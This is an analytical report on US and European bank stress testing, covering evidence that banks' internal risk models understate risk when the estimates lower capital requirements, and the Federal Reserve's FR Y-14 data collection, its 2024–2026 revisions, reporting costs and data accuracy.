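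Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 of the largest chose this method. They moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio first. Until then, the loans stayed under a standard method that did not use the bank's estimates. The banks still reported estimates for these loans, which allowed a direct comparison.

Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of the 45 banks. Both banks estimate the chance that it will default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affects its capital requirement. The two estimates should be about the same, but Behn and colleagues found that those affecting capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower. If the second bank put the chance of default at 0.5 percent, the first would typically put it between 0.36 and 0.39 percent. For a loan with the median probability of default, a gap of this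 size cut the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The table compares the two groups of loans at the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012. The risk weight is the share of a loan that counts when supervisors calculate the capital requirement.

| | Standard method | Bank's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest to highest year | 1.9–2.6% | 2.1–3.0% |
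| Average loss rate | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Average risk weight | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks estimated a lower risk for the loans in the right-hand column, but those loans defaulted more often. The banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests they knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues calculated that the capital requirement for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, higher if it had reflected actual default rates.

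Poor modeling is an unlikely explanation for the low default estimates. Supervisors tended to approve the better models first, and the approved models were better at telling future defaulters from other borrowers. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new method, so banks did not simply mark down their old ratings. But in 2010, estimates fell short of actual defaults by about 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues think that once the estimates determined capital requirements, banks used their discretion in ways that made the models less reliable, though they do not allege fraud.

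In the United States, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates of banks that shared the same loan. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, the paper measured how far each bank's estimate of the probability of default was from the median reported estimate. One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median, while another's were 69 percent above it.

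Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default. When Plosser and Santos weighted the loans by size, the gap between banks with low and high capital was as large as 1 percentage point. On a typical loan, a gap that large could change the amount that counts toward the capital requirement by a third.

The median does not show which bank was right, and a bank with little capital may simply be more optimistic than others. But optimism alone would not easily account for all of three other findings by Plosser and Santos. The same bank's estimates tended to be lower when its own capital was lower. This link was stronger for companies without publicly traded shares, where banks have more room for judgment. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates on their loans.

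Some disagreement between banks is probably honest. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found that nine large US banks gave very different default estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically high or low.

Trading risk allows a more direct test, because the bank's estimate can prove wrong the next day. Banks report their value at risk, which at the usual 99 percent level is the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Suppose a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $50 million. The Basel rules in force at the time scaled this to a ten-day figure of about $158 million and required three times as much capital, or $474 million. By reporting $40 million instead, the bank would reduce its capital requirement by about $95 million. If its losses then exceeded the reported figure too often,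 supervisors would raise the multiplier from three to as much as four. But the bank would already have benefited from the lower requirement, perhaps at a time when raising capital was especially expensive.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe lost more than they had reported they might. A bank that estimated its risk accurately would do so about 0.63 times a quarter. The average from 2002 to 2013 was 0.54, so the banks did not consistently understate their risk. The average was only 0.09 in 2002–2006, which suggests that their estimates were cautious, but it was 1.52 in 2007–2009.

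Markets fell sharply in those years, so some of the increase could reflect surprise. But Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with the other banks in the same quarter. They found that when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more of these excess losses in the next quarter. Still, the banks least prepared for the crisis might have had both shrinking capital and failing models.

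To test this, they used a rule that made supervisors stricter once a bank had recorded five excess losses in a year. A bank with four had a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faced many of the consequences. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the following quarter as banks just below it. Modeling skill is unlikely to differ enough between the two groups to explain that gap.

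A bank can report lower risk without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk depends systematically on choices such as the simulation method and the amount of past data used, and that banks with little equity choose less conservative methods. The Fed's stress test removes part of this freedom, because a bank cannot reduce its projected trading loss by assuming calm markets.

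### How banks changed their stress test models

European stress tests give a closer comparison with the Fed's, because European banks make the projections themselves. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the tests, gives every bank the same scenarios and a common method. Each bank uses its own models to project its losses over three years. Supervisors review the projections and compare them with those from their own challenger model. They may require changes before the EBA publishes the results.

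In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) examined how banks' projections changed between the 2014 and 2016 tests. They did not have the banks' actual models, so they used published loss rates to estimate how each bank's losses responded to economic growth, inflation and unemployment in each test. They could then apply the 2014 version of a bank's model to the 2016 scenario and loans.

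Suppose a bank projected losses of €4.5 billion in 2016, and its estimated 2014 model gives €6 billion for the same loans and scenario. Changing the model has reduced the bank's projected losses by €1.5 billion. Niepmann and Stebunovs found that model changes reduced losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario. The models seemed to suit the test of their own year, since the 2014 and 2016 models each gave lower losses than the other for their own year's scenario and loans.

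*How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018), a summary of the study, estimates that total projected credit losses in 2016 would have been about 28 percent higher if the banks had kept their 2014 models. For the ten banks that benefited most, the difference averaged 15 percent of their common equity.

Two good reasons to change a model, improving its accuracy and reflecting safer loans, do not seem to explain the pattern. The models' overall accuracy changed little, and the pattern remained after Niepmann and Stebunovs controlled for changes in the riskiness of the loans. Investors also seem to have been skeptical. After the results came out, banks whose model changes had reduced projected losses more saw larger rises in both their share prices and the cost of insuring their debt against default. That cost should have fallen if investors had believed the banks were safer. The figures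 for individual banks are rough because the estimated models use only three economic variables, but that would not easily produce the overall pattern.

Plosser, Santos, Niepmann and Stebunovs all worked for the Federal Reserve System, which has an interest in the conclusion that banks' models need an independent check. But the German study and the university research on trading risk reached similar results with different data and methods.

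Together, the studies provide good evidence that banks' estimates drift downward when a lower figure saves them capital. They also point to a weakness in the Fed's own method, which still uses the bank's internal rating for companies without traded shares. Plosser and Santos found the strongest link between low capital and low estimates for these companies.

### What loan records can show before totals do

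The Fed's reasons for adding fields to the FR Y-14Q in May 2026 show what it hopes to learn from individual records. For example, a company that owes $190 million might have promised its bank to keep its debt below four times its annual earnings. If it earns $50 million, the ratio is 3.8. If earnings fall to $40 million, the ratio rises to 4.75 and the company breaks this covenant, even though it is still making every payment. The bank's totals for corporate loans and overdue loans would not change.

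A covenant breach gives the lender rights similar to those it has after a missed payment, and breaches are more common than missed payments. The Federal Reserve therefore wants to use data on breaches to monitor loans and improve its models. After a breach, banks must report whether they have amended the agreement. The Fed had also planned to collect data on breaches of nonfinancial covenants, but dropped the plan after a commenter argued that the definitions were ambiguous.

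Fees matter because an interest rate may show only part of what a borrower pays. Suppose a company has drawn $20 million of a $100 million credit line at 6 percent interest, and pays a 0.5 percent fee on the unused part. The bank earns $1.2 million a year in interest and $400,000 in fees. A supervisor who saw only the interest rate would miss a quarter of the bank's income from the loan, and could misjudge how much the bank charges for the risk. The Fed also expects the data to improve its revenue projections.

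Another new set of fields identifies the financial sponsor, such as a private equity firm, that controls a corporate borrower. Suppose one private equity firm controls eight companies that each borrow $250 million from a different large bank. Each bank sees one loan of moderate size, but the Fed can see that $2 billion of lending depends on a single owner, because every record includes the sponsor's name and identification number. Banks report a sponsor only if it owns at least 25 percent of the borrower, and if several owners qualify, they report only the largest.

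No single bank could make this connection from its own books, however good its risk models were. Nor could it detect disagreements between lenders. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used confidential supervisory data to compare the default probabilities that banks reported to the Fed for the same loan. After allowing for the risk of the borrower and the loan, they found that borrowers paid higher interest margins on new loans when banks disagreed more, for instance because their credit models differed.

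Supervisors can also use the records to correct their own assumptions. FR Y-14Q data led the Fed to assume smaller drawdowns on some corporate credit lines in the 2026 test, which lowered the banks' projected losses.

Commenters objected that banks do not always gather the financial data on NDFIs that the Fed will now require. The Fed excluded special purpose entities, which are companies set up to hold particular assets or carry out one transaction, and lets banks leave a field blank if they do not have the information. It expects banks to report as completely as possible and may question them if they omit something important. But if a bank has never asked a fund for its accounts, the Fed will not get that information from the new fields.

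A standing collection is also slow to change. The Fed proposed these fields in June 2024 and will first receive most of them for December 31, 2026, two and a half years later, partly because banks need time to change their systems while they continue filing. Supervisors may see trouble in detailed records before borrowers miss payments, but they must first suspect a risk to ask for the right field. Until banks report that field, supervisors may need a special data request, much as they did in 2009.

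### Why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator missed their failure

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee payments to investors on securities backed by those mortgages. Before the financial crisis, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), set a capital requirement for them using a stress test that modeled how their mortgages would perform when house prices fell. The government nonetheless had to take control of both companies in September 2008.

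OFHEO's stress test was the only one in the US tied to capital requirements before the Fed's, according to Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015). In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, they examined OFHEO's model of 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two problems. OFHEO never changed the model's equations or re-estimated their parameters while the rule was in force, and its house-price scenario was too mild.

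An outdated model can produce a bad estimate from accurate records. Suppose that 2 percent of borrowers with a certain credit score and an 80 percent loan-to-value ratio defaulted during the period used to fit the model. Lenders later stop checking incomes carefully, and 6 percent of new borrowers with the same score and ratio default. The regulator receives the correct score and ratio for every loan, but its model still projects 2 percent. The regulator could find the error by comparing projected defaults with recent ones, but the error will remain until it changes the model.

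A model with the right equations can still miss losses if the scenario is too mild. On a mortgage with an 80 percent loan-to-value ratio, the lender can still recover the whole debt after a 10 percent fall in house prices, but not after a 30 percent fall. A regulator who considered only the smaller fall would miss this loss, even with more detailed data on the loan.

Publishing the model did not prevent the failure either. In an earlier draft, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), Frame and colleagues described the OFHEO test as complex and fully disclosed.

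The Fed addresses some of these problems by refitting its models with new data each year and using scenarios that can include events that have never happened. But it also tries to prevent sudden changes in results. If a new modeling approach would change any bank's common equity ratio by at least 0.5 percentage points, the Fed generally averages the old and new models' results in the first year. This rule does not apply when the Fed only refits an existing model to new data. Under the rule, if a corrected model raised a bank's projected loss from $4 billion to $8 billion, the Fed would use $6 billion at first, so half of the known error would remain for a year.

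An error in a common model also affects every bank the model covers. If the Fed's card model projects losses that are 20 percent too low, every bank with card loans will hold too little capital for them. The results will still help show which bank is riskier, but they will make the system as a whole look safer than it is. Banks' separate models may have different errors, although the studies of self-reported risk suggest that many of those errors would also favor the banks.

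Supervisors can have their own incentives. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2015 study by Bird and colleagues, which found that the Fed appeared to publish capital projections that were too favorable to large banks and too harsh on poorly capitalized ones. This suggests that an independent estimate can still be biased.

### The euro area has loan data but starts from banks' projections

The euro area also collects loan-level data, through its AnaCredit register of individual bank loans to companies and other organizations. But the EU-wide stress tests start from banks' own projections, so a supervisor can hold detailed records without using them to replace the banks' estimates.

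Germany's experience shows the risk of this approach. From 2008, the central bank's register recorded the banks' default estimates and which borrowers later defaulted. Supervisors had approved the banks' models, which the banks had to check every year. Behn and colleagues still found that estimates for loans under those models were below actual default rates every year from 2008 to 2012. The authorities had data that could show the problem, but they continued to base capital requirements on the banks' own estimates.

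European supervisors' challenger models did not prevent the changes that Niepmann and Stebunovs found in 2016 either. Their study also suggests that supervisors paid more attention to weaker banks. Banks with less spare capital tended to improve their models' accuracy between the two tests, while stronger banks' models tended to become less accurate. A supervisor with limited staff may have to choose which banks' projections to challenge, whereas a common model covers all of them.

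Even so, a bank's own model can help a supervisor learn about risks specific to that bank. *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*, a paper by the financial software company FIS, describes a 2026 exercise for 110 banks supervised by the European Central Bank. Each bank had to find a geopolitical scenario that would reduce its common equity ratio by at least 3 percentage points and trace how the losses would arise. One bank might be most exposed to a trade embargo and another to an energy shortage. The Fed's main test would not identify such bank-specific scenarios, because it applies the same recession to every bank.

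## The banks' case that the collection costs too much

Reporting the detail in the FR Y-14 takes banks staff time. The Federal Reserve estimates that the 35 filers spend 761,839 hours a year on the reports, at a cost of about $55 million. Those hours are 10.1 percent of the total paperwork burden that the Fed's board places on everyone who files its forms.

The cost is small for companies with at least $100 billion in assets, even if the Fed has greatly underestimated it. The banks' objections to particular fields are stronger, and the Fed accepted several of them when it revised the reports in May 2026.

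### The official estimate

| Task | Filers | Times a year | Hours each time | Total hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR Y-14M (monthly) | 33 | 12 | 1,049 | 415,404 |
| FR Y-14Q (quarterly) | 35 | 4 | 1,865 | 261,100 |
| FR Y-14A (annual) | 35 | 1 | 1,373 | 48,055 |
| Attestation | 8 | 1 | 2,560 | 20,480 |
| System upkeep | 35 | 1 | 480 | 16,800 |
| Total | | | | 761,839 |

Attestation is a senior officer's signed statement about the accuracy of the data and the controls behind them. The eight filers in that row spend almost twice as long on it as on the annual report.

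A bank that files all three reports spends 1,373 hours a year on the annual one, 7,460 on the quarterly one and 12,588 on the monthly one. The total is 21,421 hours, or about eleven people working 2,000 hours each. A company that starts filing also needs an estimated 7,200 hours to set up its systems, but the Fed expected no new filers when it made this estimate.

The monthly report takes more than half of the hours because banks file it so often. If they filed the same records once a quarter, and each filing still took 1,049 hours, they would save about 277,000 hours a year, more than they spend on the whole quarterly report. The stress test alone may not need monthly filings, since the Fed projects losses quarter by quarter, but supervisors also use the records to monitor banks between tests.

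The new fields that the Fed approved in May 2026 add little work by comparison. The Fed expects the revision to take 12,989 hours a year, which raises the annual total by 1.7 percent to 774,828 hours.

### Why the true cost is probably higher

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, federal agencies must estimate how much work their forms create and ask the public for comments. The White House's Office of Management and Budget usually decides whether to approve a form, but in 1984 it delegated that decision to the Fed for the Fed's own forms. The Fed therefore judges whether the data it wants are worth the cost, while the banks bear about 95 percent of the official estimate of the combined cost. The Fed's share is about $3 million a year, which it spends collecting and processing the reports.

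To get from hours to dollars, the Federal Reserve assumes a mix of staff and uses their average wages across the United States:

- 30 percent office and administrative staff, at $24 an hour;
- 45 percent financial managers, at $87;
- 15 percent lawyers, at $88;
- 10 percent chief executives, at $126.

At the average of $72.15 an hour, 761,839 hours cost $54,966,684. This figure leaves out employee benefits, software, data storage and outside contractors. The list also omits programmers, whom banks need to extract millions of records from their systems. If the missing items cost as much as the wages, the total would be about $110 million.

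The hours are harder to check, because the Fed doesn't show how it calculated the average for each report. One comparison suggests that the figure for the annual report is too low. Banks have had to send documents explaining the methods behind their projections, and Aiken and colleagues estimated that ending this requirement would save more than 10,000 pages per bank on average. The 1,373 hours for the annual report would allow about eight minutes for each of 10,000 pages, even if the bank spent no time on the projections themselves. That is very little time to write and check a page of technical explanation, though banks may reuse many pages from the year before or send documents they would have written anyway.

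The estimate for the 2026 revision raises a similar doubt. It works out to 371 hours a year for each filer, or about nine weeks of one person's time. A bank that spent all of that time on 10,000 corporate loans would have 33 seconds per loan each quarter. That may be enough if the bank's systems already hold the new data in the right form, but not if an employee has to open the loan agreement and look for its covenants and fees.

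The Federal Reserve's summary of the comments on the revision contains no competing estimate of the total cost. But even if the Fed's estimate is far too low, the cost is small compared with the capital requirements that depend on the data. At the Fed's hourly rate, a bank filing all three reports spends about $1.5 million a year, and ten times that would be $15 million. A data error that adds $1 billion to a bank's projected after-tax losses can raise its capital requirement by $1 billion. If shareholders' money costs the bank 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, that extra capital costs it an additional $50 million a year.

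Smaller filers pay more relative to their size. A company with $120 billion in assets that spends $1.5 million on the reports pays $12.50 for every $1 million of assets, while a company twenty times its size spending the same amount pays about 63 cents. The gap is probably narrower in practice, because smaller companies can fall below the materiality thresholds for some schedules and don't have to file them. But a company has to build and maintain a system for each schedule it files, whether it reports 10,000 loans or a million.

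### What the Fed proposed in 2024 and adopted in 2026

In June 2024, the Federal Reserve's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* set out many changes, most of them to the quarterly report. The Fed received six letters, three from financial industry groups, one from a bank and two from organizations connected with small business investment companies, which are funds that invest in small firms. Fed staff then met banks, industry groups and a law firm to discuss the letters.

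The Federal Reserve published its decisions in May 2026, with a summary of the comments that does not name their writers. The main disputes ended as follows:

| Proposed data | Objection | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finances of NDFI borrowers | Banks do not always use or collect this information | Adopted, but not for special purpose entities and some similar borrowers |
| Financial sponsors that control corporate borrowers | The definition is too broad | Adopted for sponsors that own at least 25 percent |
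| Breaches of loan covenants | Banks' financial systems may not record them, and some definitions are unclear | Adopted for financial covenants only |
| Loan fees | Fees vary greatly, and reporting them is costly and of little benefit | Adopted for fees charged, dropped for fees collected |
| Repayment schedules (amortization) of corporate loans | Costly and of little benefit | Dropped |
| Results of exploratory market shocks | The requirements are unclear and the work is heavy | Dropped |
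| Extra year-end counterparty filing | It would barely differ from an existing filing | Dropped |

Exploratory market shocks are additional sets of hypothetical price moves that the Fed uses to look for risks. They do not affect capital requirements. The Fed had expected to run two a year, and one commenter asked it to promise not to run more.

The changes the Fed proposed in 2024 would have added 578 hours a year for each filer. The version it adopted adds 371, or 36 percent less. Some of that reduction may not last, because the Fed postponed certain requests and later proposed new versions of them.

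### Data that banks do not use in lending

One commenter asked the Fed to require NDFI financial data only when a bank uses them to approve or monitor a loan. This test would be convenient because the bank would already have everything it had to report and wouldn't have to ask borrowers for figures it doesn't need.

The test would leave the Fed with little information about the borrowers that worry it most. The Fed put large banks' exposure to nondepository financial institutions at about $2 trillion at the end of 2022. Because banks did not have to report these borrowers' finances, the corporate schedule had financial data for less than half of the total amount banks had committed to lend.

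A bank and a supervisor also have different reasons to look at a borrower's accounts. A bank may sensibly lend to a fund that has pledged good collateral without studying the fund's other debts. But if many funds have borrowed short-term and have to sell the same assets at once, the price of those assets falls and every lender's collateral loses value. A supervisor needs to know about the funds' debts to anticipate this, even if no single bank needed that information to make its loan.

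Banks may leave a field blank when they don't have the information, but they still have to check which of the 31 fields they can fill in for each fund.

The Fed reduced the cost of reporting collateral values by accepting older data. Until now, banks have had to report a market value only for certain loans whose collateral they revalue regularly, so the field is often empty. The Fed will require a value for every secured corporate loan. When a commenter asked what to do if a bank never revalues the collateral, the Fed told banks to report the value from when they made the loan. Suppose a bank lent in 2021 against machinery worth $10 million and never revalued it. The bank will still report $10 million in 2026, even if the machinery would sell for only $4 million by then. This adds almost no work for the bank, but the Fed could badly underestimate the loss from a default if it treats the figure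 as current.

The compromise on fees probably loses less information. Banks must report the closing fees, facility fees and unused commitment fees that they charge, but not the amounts they collect. A bank can usually find the fees it charges in the loan contract, but it would have to trace payments through its accounts to find what it collected. The Fed can also learn most of what it wants to know about how the bank priced the loan from the fees in the contract.

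### Conflicting definitions and duplicate requests

If two reports define the same thing differently, a bank has to classify its loans twice and explain why the totals do not match. The Fed proposed new fields for loans that a bank modifies because the borrower is in financial difficulty. A commenter pointed out that the proposed definition differed from the one in the FR Y-9C, and the Fed adopted the FR Y-9C definition. The 25 percent threshold for financial sponsors likewise matches the one in the Shared National Credit report.

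The Fed also corrected a field that did not match industry practice. It had proposed measuring the size of healthcare properties in square feet, but after a comment it switched to the number of beds, which is the standard measure.

The Fed refused to align the reports when it would have lost information by doing so. Several commenters wanted its categories for nondepository financial institutions to match those in the Call Report, the quarterly report that individual banks file. The Fed kept its finer categories, which mean more work for the banks but let it distinguish a private credit fund from a broker-dealer. A second definition of a modified loan would not have given it comparable information.

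Banks' comments also stopped the Fed from collecting some nearly useless data. The Fed had proposed three new totals for each bank's first mortgages: the debt on loans that ended in foreclosure or a similar process, the money the bank recovered, and payments from mortgage insurance and other protection. Banks already report these amounts for individual loans. Commenters noticed that the instructions for the new totals included repossessed houses, while the schedule's general instructions excluded them. The Fed dropped the totals after concluding that they would have missed most of the loans they were meant to cover.

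Banks already report their counterparties four times a year, but the fourth-quarter filing gives figures as of the date of the global market shock, which the Fed has set between October 1 and March 1. The Fed wanted an extra filing as of December 31. A commenter replied that the figures would hardly differ from those on the shock date, and the Fed agreed that the difference was limited.

But the Fed had proposed the filing to close a gap in its counterparty data, and dropping the filing left that gap open. If the Fed chose October 10 as the shock date, its next regular counterparty data would be for March 31, almost six months later. The Fed had noted that it lacked up-to-date data during past periods of instability, when it needed them most.

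The objection may also weaken. Aiken and colleagues described a plan to choose the shock date from the twelve months ending around October 1 of the year before the test. For the 2026 test, this would have allowed any date from October 1, 2024, to September 30, 2025. Positions from a date in February 2025 would be a poor substitute for those at the end of December.

### Fields that had outlived their use

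The 2024 proposal also contained evidence for the banks' view that the reports accumulate unnecessary fields. The Fed proposed to retire about a dozen items that it no longer needed or that banks reported inconsistently. The instructions required every bank to enter "NA" for one of these items, and another recorded whether the interest on a corporate loan was taxable. The Fed said several of the counterparty items had proved of minimal value for supervision.

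New filers also had to provide consumer loan history back to January 2007 and revenue history back to March 2009. A bank that started filing at the end of 2026 would have had to provide about 20 years of consumer loan data, possibly including records from systems it had replaced long before. The Fed reduced both requirements to five years, and a commenter welcomed the change.

Banks save more when the Fed drops a field before they have built anything for it, as it did with corporate loan repayment schedules, than when it retires a field they already report. Retiring a field does not recover the money banks spent on building it, and it may not save much afterward, since an automated system can keep producing an unused field at little cost.

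### Time to change systems

The Federal Reserve first proposed to collect the new quarterly and monthly data as of September 30, 2024. The comment period ended on August 20, which would have left banks less than six weeks before the first reporting date. In that time, the Fed would also have had to read the comments and publish final instructions.

Commenters said they needed time to change their systems, test them and check the figures. One suggested that four quarters after the final notice would be enough for most changes. The Federal Reserve published that notice on May 20, 2026, and set December 31 as the first reporting date for most of the new data. Banks usually have 52 days to file, so the first quarterly submission is due about nine months after the notice.

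The Fed said it could not wait longer for the data because it needed them to address emerging risks. But it had taken 21 months after the comment period ended to decide. Giving the banks another three months to prepare would have added little to that delay. The banks could not have started in 2024 without risking wasted work, because the Fed later narrowed or dropped many of the proposals.

The Fed's slow answers to technical questions add to the banks' work. Until a bank gets an answer about the instructions, it has to rely on its best understanding of them, and it may have to change its system again if that turns out to be wrong. A backlog of 89 questions had built up. By the time the Fed adopted the revision in May 2026, it had answered 76 of them, and most of the others had been withdrawn or dealt with elsewhere.

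### The October 2025 proposal

While it was still considering the 2024 changes, the Fed proposed another revision in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), which combined cuts to the FR Y-14 with new requests.

The largest cut would end the requirement that banks send supporting documentation with the annual report. At 30 pages an hour, reading 10,000 pages from a single bank would take more than eight working weeks. Aiken and colleagues wrote that supervisors no longer needed much of this material to assess the banks' submissions. The Fed would also drop about 20 home equity fields and some mailing-address fields that a commenter on the 2024 proposal had asked it to remove.

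Supervisors could still ask a bank for similar documents when they had a particular reason. If they asked rarely, banks would avoid most of the work. But the Fed also proposed to start its projections of banks' fee income from the banks' own forecasts. If it made both changes, it would rely more on those forecasts but no longer automatically receive an explanation of how the banks made them.

The Fed would, however, collect more data on hedges and on agreements to share credit card revenue and losses. It already collected data on these agreements through a separate request, so moving them into the FR Y-14 would raise the reports' official hours by more than it added to banks' work. Similarly, ending the documentation requirement would lower the official hours even if supervisors kept asking for some of the documents. The FR Y-14 estimate therefore covers only part of what banks have to send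 their supervisors.

Banks sometimes ask for more fields. In response to the 2024 proposal, one commenter asked the Fed to record whether a bank had hedged a loan with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the borrower defaults. A commenter also suggested a new sub-schedule for another kind of hedge. The Fed had proposed neither. Reporting a hedge will often lower a bank's projected losses and therefore its capital requirement, while reporting covenant breaches may raise both. So when a bank objects to the cost of a field, the field's effect on capital may be part of the reason. The requests for hedge data were still reasonable, because a model that leaves out a working hedge overstates the bank's losses.

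The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized its changes to the stress test on September 30. The final rules largely matched the 2025 proposals, so the Fed probably adopted most of the reporting changes too, although 鲍's article on the rules does not mention the FR Y-14.

### Measuring what each field is worth

The Fed and the banks could settle many of these disputes by measuring how much each field changes the projected losses. The Fed would run a model with the real data, then run it again with one field replaced by an average. For example, it could give every mortgage borrower at a bank the same credit score and see how much the bank's projected losses changed.

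The October 2025 proposal contains a possible standard for judging the result. The Fed would treat a model change as material if it could move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average ratio by at least 0.1 points. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, 0.2 points is $1 billion. If removing a field changed that bank's projected losses by only $10 million, and other banks' by no more than that, the Fed would need another reason to keep collecting the field.

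In its 2024 proposal and its 2026 decision, the Fed explained why it wanted each new field but did not estimate how much any of them would change a bank's projected losses. It could produce such estimates for fields it already collects, much as Aiken and colleagues did for groups of model changes.

The test would have to use a severe recession. If house prices fall 5 percent and a sale costs 10 percent of the price, the household with a $400,000 house, a $280,000 first mortgage and a $60,000 home equity loan would have $342,000 from the sale, enough to repay both loans. The address-matching data that connect the two loans therefore don't change the projected loss. If prices fall 29 percent, using the data lowers the projected recovery on the home equity loan from $60,000 to zero.

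Testing one field at a time could also mislead the Fed when two fields carry similar information. Removing either the borrower's credit score or the record of late payments might barely change the projection, because the model could still use the other. Removing both might make the projection much worse, so the Fed would also have to test groups of fields.

A field can also be useful to supervisors without changing the stress test result. Loss models may not use the names of financial sponsors, but supervisors can use those names to see when several banks have lent to companies with the same owner. For such fields, the Fed could instead report how often supervisors used them and what they found.

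The Fed does not yet have the data to test new fields, but it could first ask a few banks for past records on a sample of loans. For covenant breaches, a sample from 2018 to 2022 would show how many borrowers missed a payment after a breach, and whether the banks' internal ratings had already shown the same risk.

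## Whether the data are accurate enough to set capital requirements

Nobody outside the Fed and the banks can measure how accurate the FR Y-14 records are, because the Fed publishes neither the data nor an error rate. Outsiders can still examine what causes errors and how the Fed looks for them. Its checks work best on missing or impossible values and on totals that do not add up. They are worse at catching values that are wrong but plausible.

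If a bank overstates some loan balances and understates others, the errors largely cancel when the Fed adds up thousands of loans. Errors in loan-to-value ratios may not cancel. Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of mortgages, all with a ratio of 65 percent. In a recession, 4 percent of them default, and the bank recovers $63.90 for every $100 a house was once worth. The bank loses 1.7 percent of the defaulted debt, or about $7 million. If it wrongly records half of the loans at 55 percent and half at 75 percent, the average ratio is still 65 percent, but the projected loss rises to about $30 million. The loans recorded at 75 percent are projected to lose 14.8 percent of the defaulted debt, and the loans recorded at 55 percent cannot offset this because their losses cannot fall below zero.

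A bank that applies the wrong definition to a whole portfolio does more damage, because every record is then wrong in the same way.

### Where errors come from

Many large banks grew by merger, and their older records may be spread across systems that do not match. Foreign banks had a similar problem in 2016, when Federal Reserve rules required the larger ones to put their US subsidiaries under a single holding company. One of these holding companies later asked whether it could leave out past operational losses from products discontinued before it was formed. The Federal Reserve replied in February 2019, in its published answers to banks' questions, that the company had to report every loss in its records.

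A bank also asked about reporting losses it had not finished checking. Its staff needed a quarter to review each batch and match it to the accounts, so they would not finish checking losses recorded by June 30 until the end of September, after the June report was due. Some older losses might never match the accounts. The Fed told the bank to report all these losses and document why it could not match the older ones. This gives the Fed a fuller history, but some of the entries are unverified.

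Other errors arise because the bank never kept the information. In 2017 a bank asked the Fed whether it could report partly secured consumer loans as unsecured, because its systems did not record the secured amount. The Fed told it to make every effort to split the balance, but allowed it to report the whole loan as unsecured if that was impossible. A $10,000 loan with $6,000 of collateral would then look riskier than it is. A loan secured by machinery looks safer than it is if the bank reports an old collateral value after the machinery has lost most of its worth.

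Unclear instructions cause errors that are harder to find, because each bank's data can be consistent with its own reading. The May 2026 notice contains an example in the rules for the credit valuation adjustment, the amount a bank subtracts from the value of its derivatives because the other party may default. Banks report how much this adjustment changes when market prices move. The answer depends on their assumptions, so the Fed had proposed four common ones:

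- the bank needs 10 business days to close out its contracts after a counterparty stops posting collateral;
- the level of exposure at which a counterparty must post collateral stays flat;
- there are "no gains from netting", which means offsetting what the two parties owe each other;
- no contract requires extra collateral after a credit downgrade.

A commenter asked what the second and third assumptions meant. The Federal Reserve agreed they were ambiguous and decided that the 10-day period and the downgrade assumption would be enough. But in the next paragraph, it wrote that the revised instructions specify the 10-day period and "no gains from netting". It had just dropped the netting assumption as unclear, so the second statement is probably a drafting mistake.

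The choice could change the figures a great deal. Suppose a counterparty owes a bank $100 million on one contract, and the bank owes it $60 million on another. The bank's exposure is $40 million with netting and $100 million without it. Two banks with identical contracts could therefore report very different sensitivities if they relied on different paragraphs of the notice. The requirement applies to data for December 31, 2026.

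The Fed also had to rule on when banks should enter "0" and when they should enter "Null" in the fields for loan workouts, which are arrangements to help a borrower who is struggling to pay. If a borrower completes a forbearance plan (a temporary pause or cut in payments) in March, the bank enters the plan's code in the March report, "0" in April, and "Null" from May onward. It also enters "Null" for a loan that has never been in a workout, so from May the Fed has to use earlier reports or other fields to tell the two loans apart. If a bank has been entering "0" for loans that never needed help, the Fed could mistake healthy loans for recent workouts.

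A definition can also determine which model the Fed uses. In 2017 a bank with no full-service foreign branches asked where to report credit cards held by foreign students with addresses abroad. The Fed told it to use the customer's principal address. Under the May 2026 revision, banks must instead use the location of the office that holds the loan, which makes the same cards domestic. According to the Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025), the Fed uses the default formula for domestic cards but projects write-offs directly for international consumer loans. A student's card could therefore have a different projected loss under each definition, even if the student were equally likely to repay.

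### Edit checks

Edit checks are the first control after a bank files, and the bank has to correct or explain any value they flag. It is hard to decide how large a discrepancy should trigger a flag. If two reports put the same portfolio at $10 billion and $10.04 billion, a check with a tolerance of 0.1 percent flags the difference, while one with a tolerance of 0.5 percent lets it pass. A tight tolerance finds more errors but makes staff explain many harmless differences.

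Banks have complained about this since the early years of the collection. The Clearing House's *TCH Comments on Capital Assessment and Stress Testing Collection Proposal* (2013) summarizes a letter in which several bank trade groups asked for minor adjustments to the tolerances. Some checks also became unnecessary. In *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities* (2016), the Federal Reserve removed an old measure of capital from the reports but kept its fields in the technical file format, because changing the format could have caused new errors. Banks did not want to answer queries about the unused fields, so the Fed turned off the checks on them.

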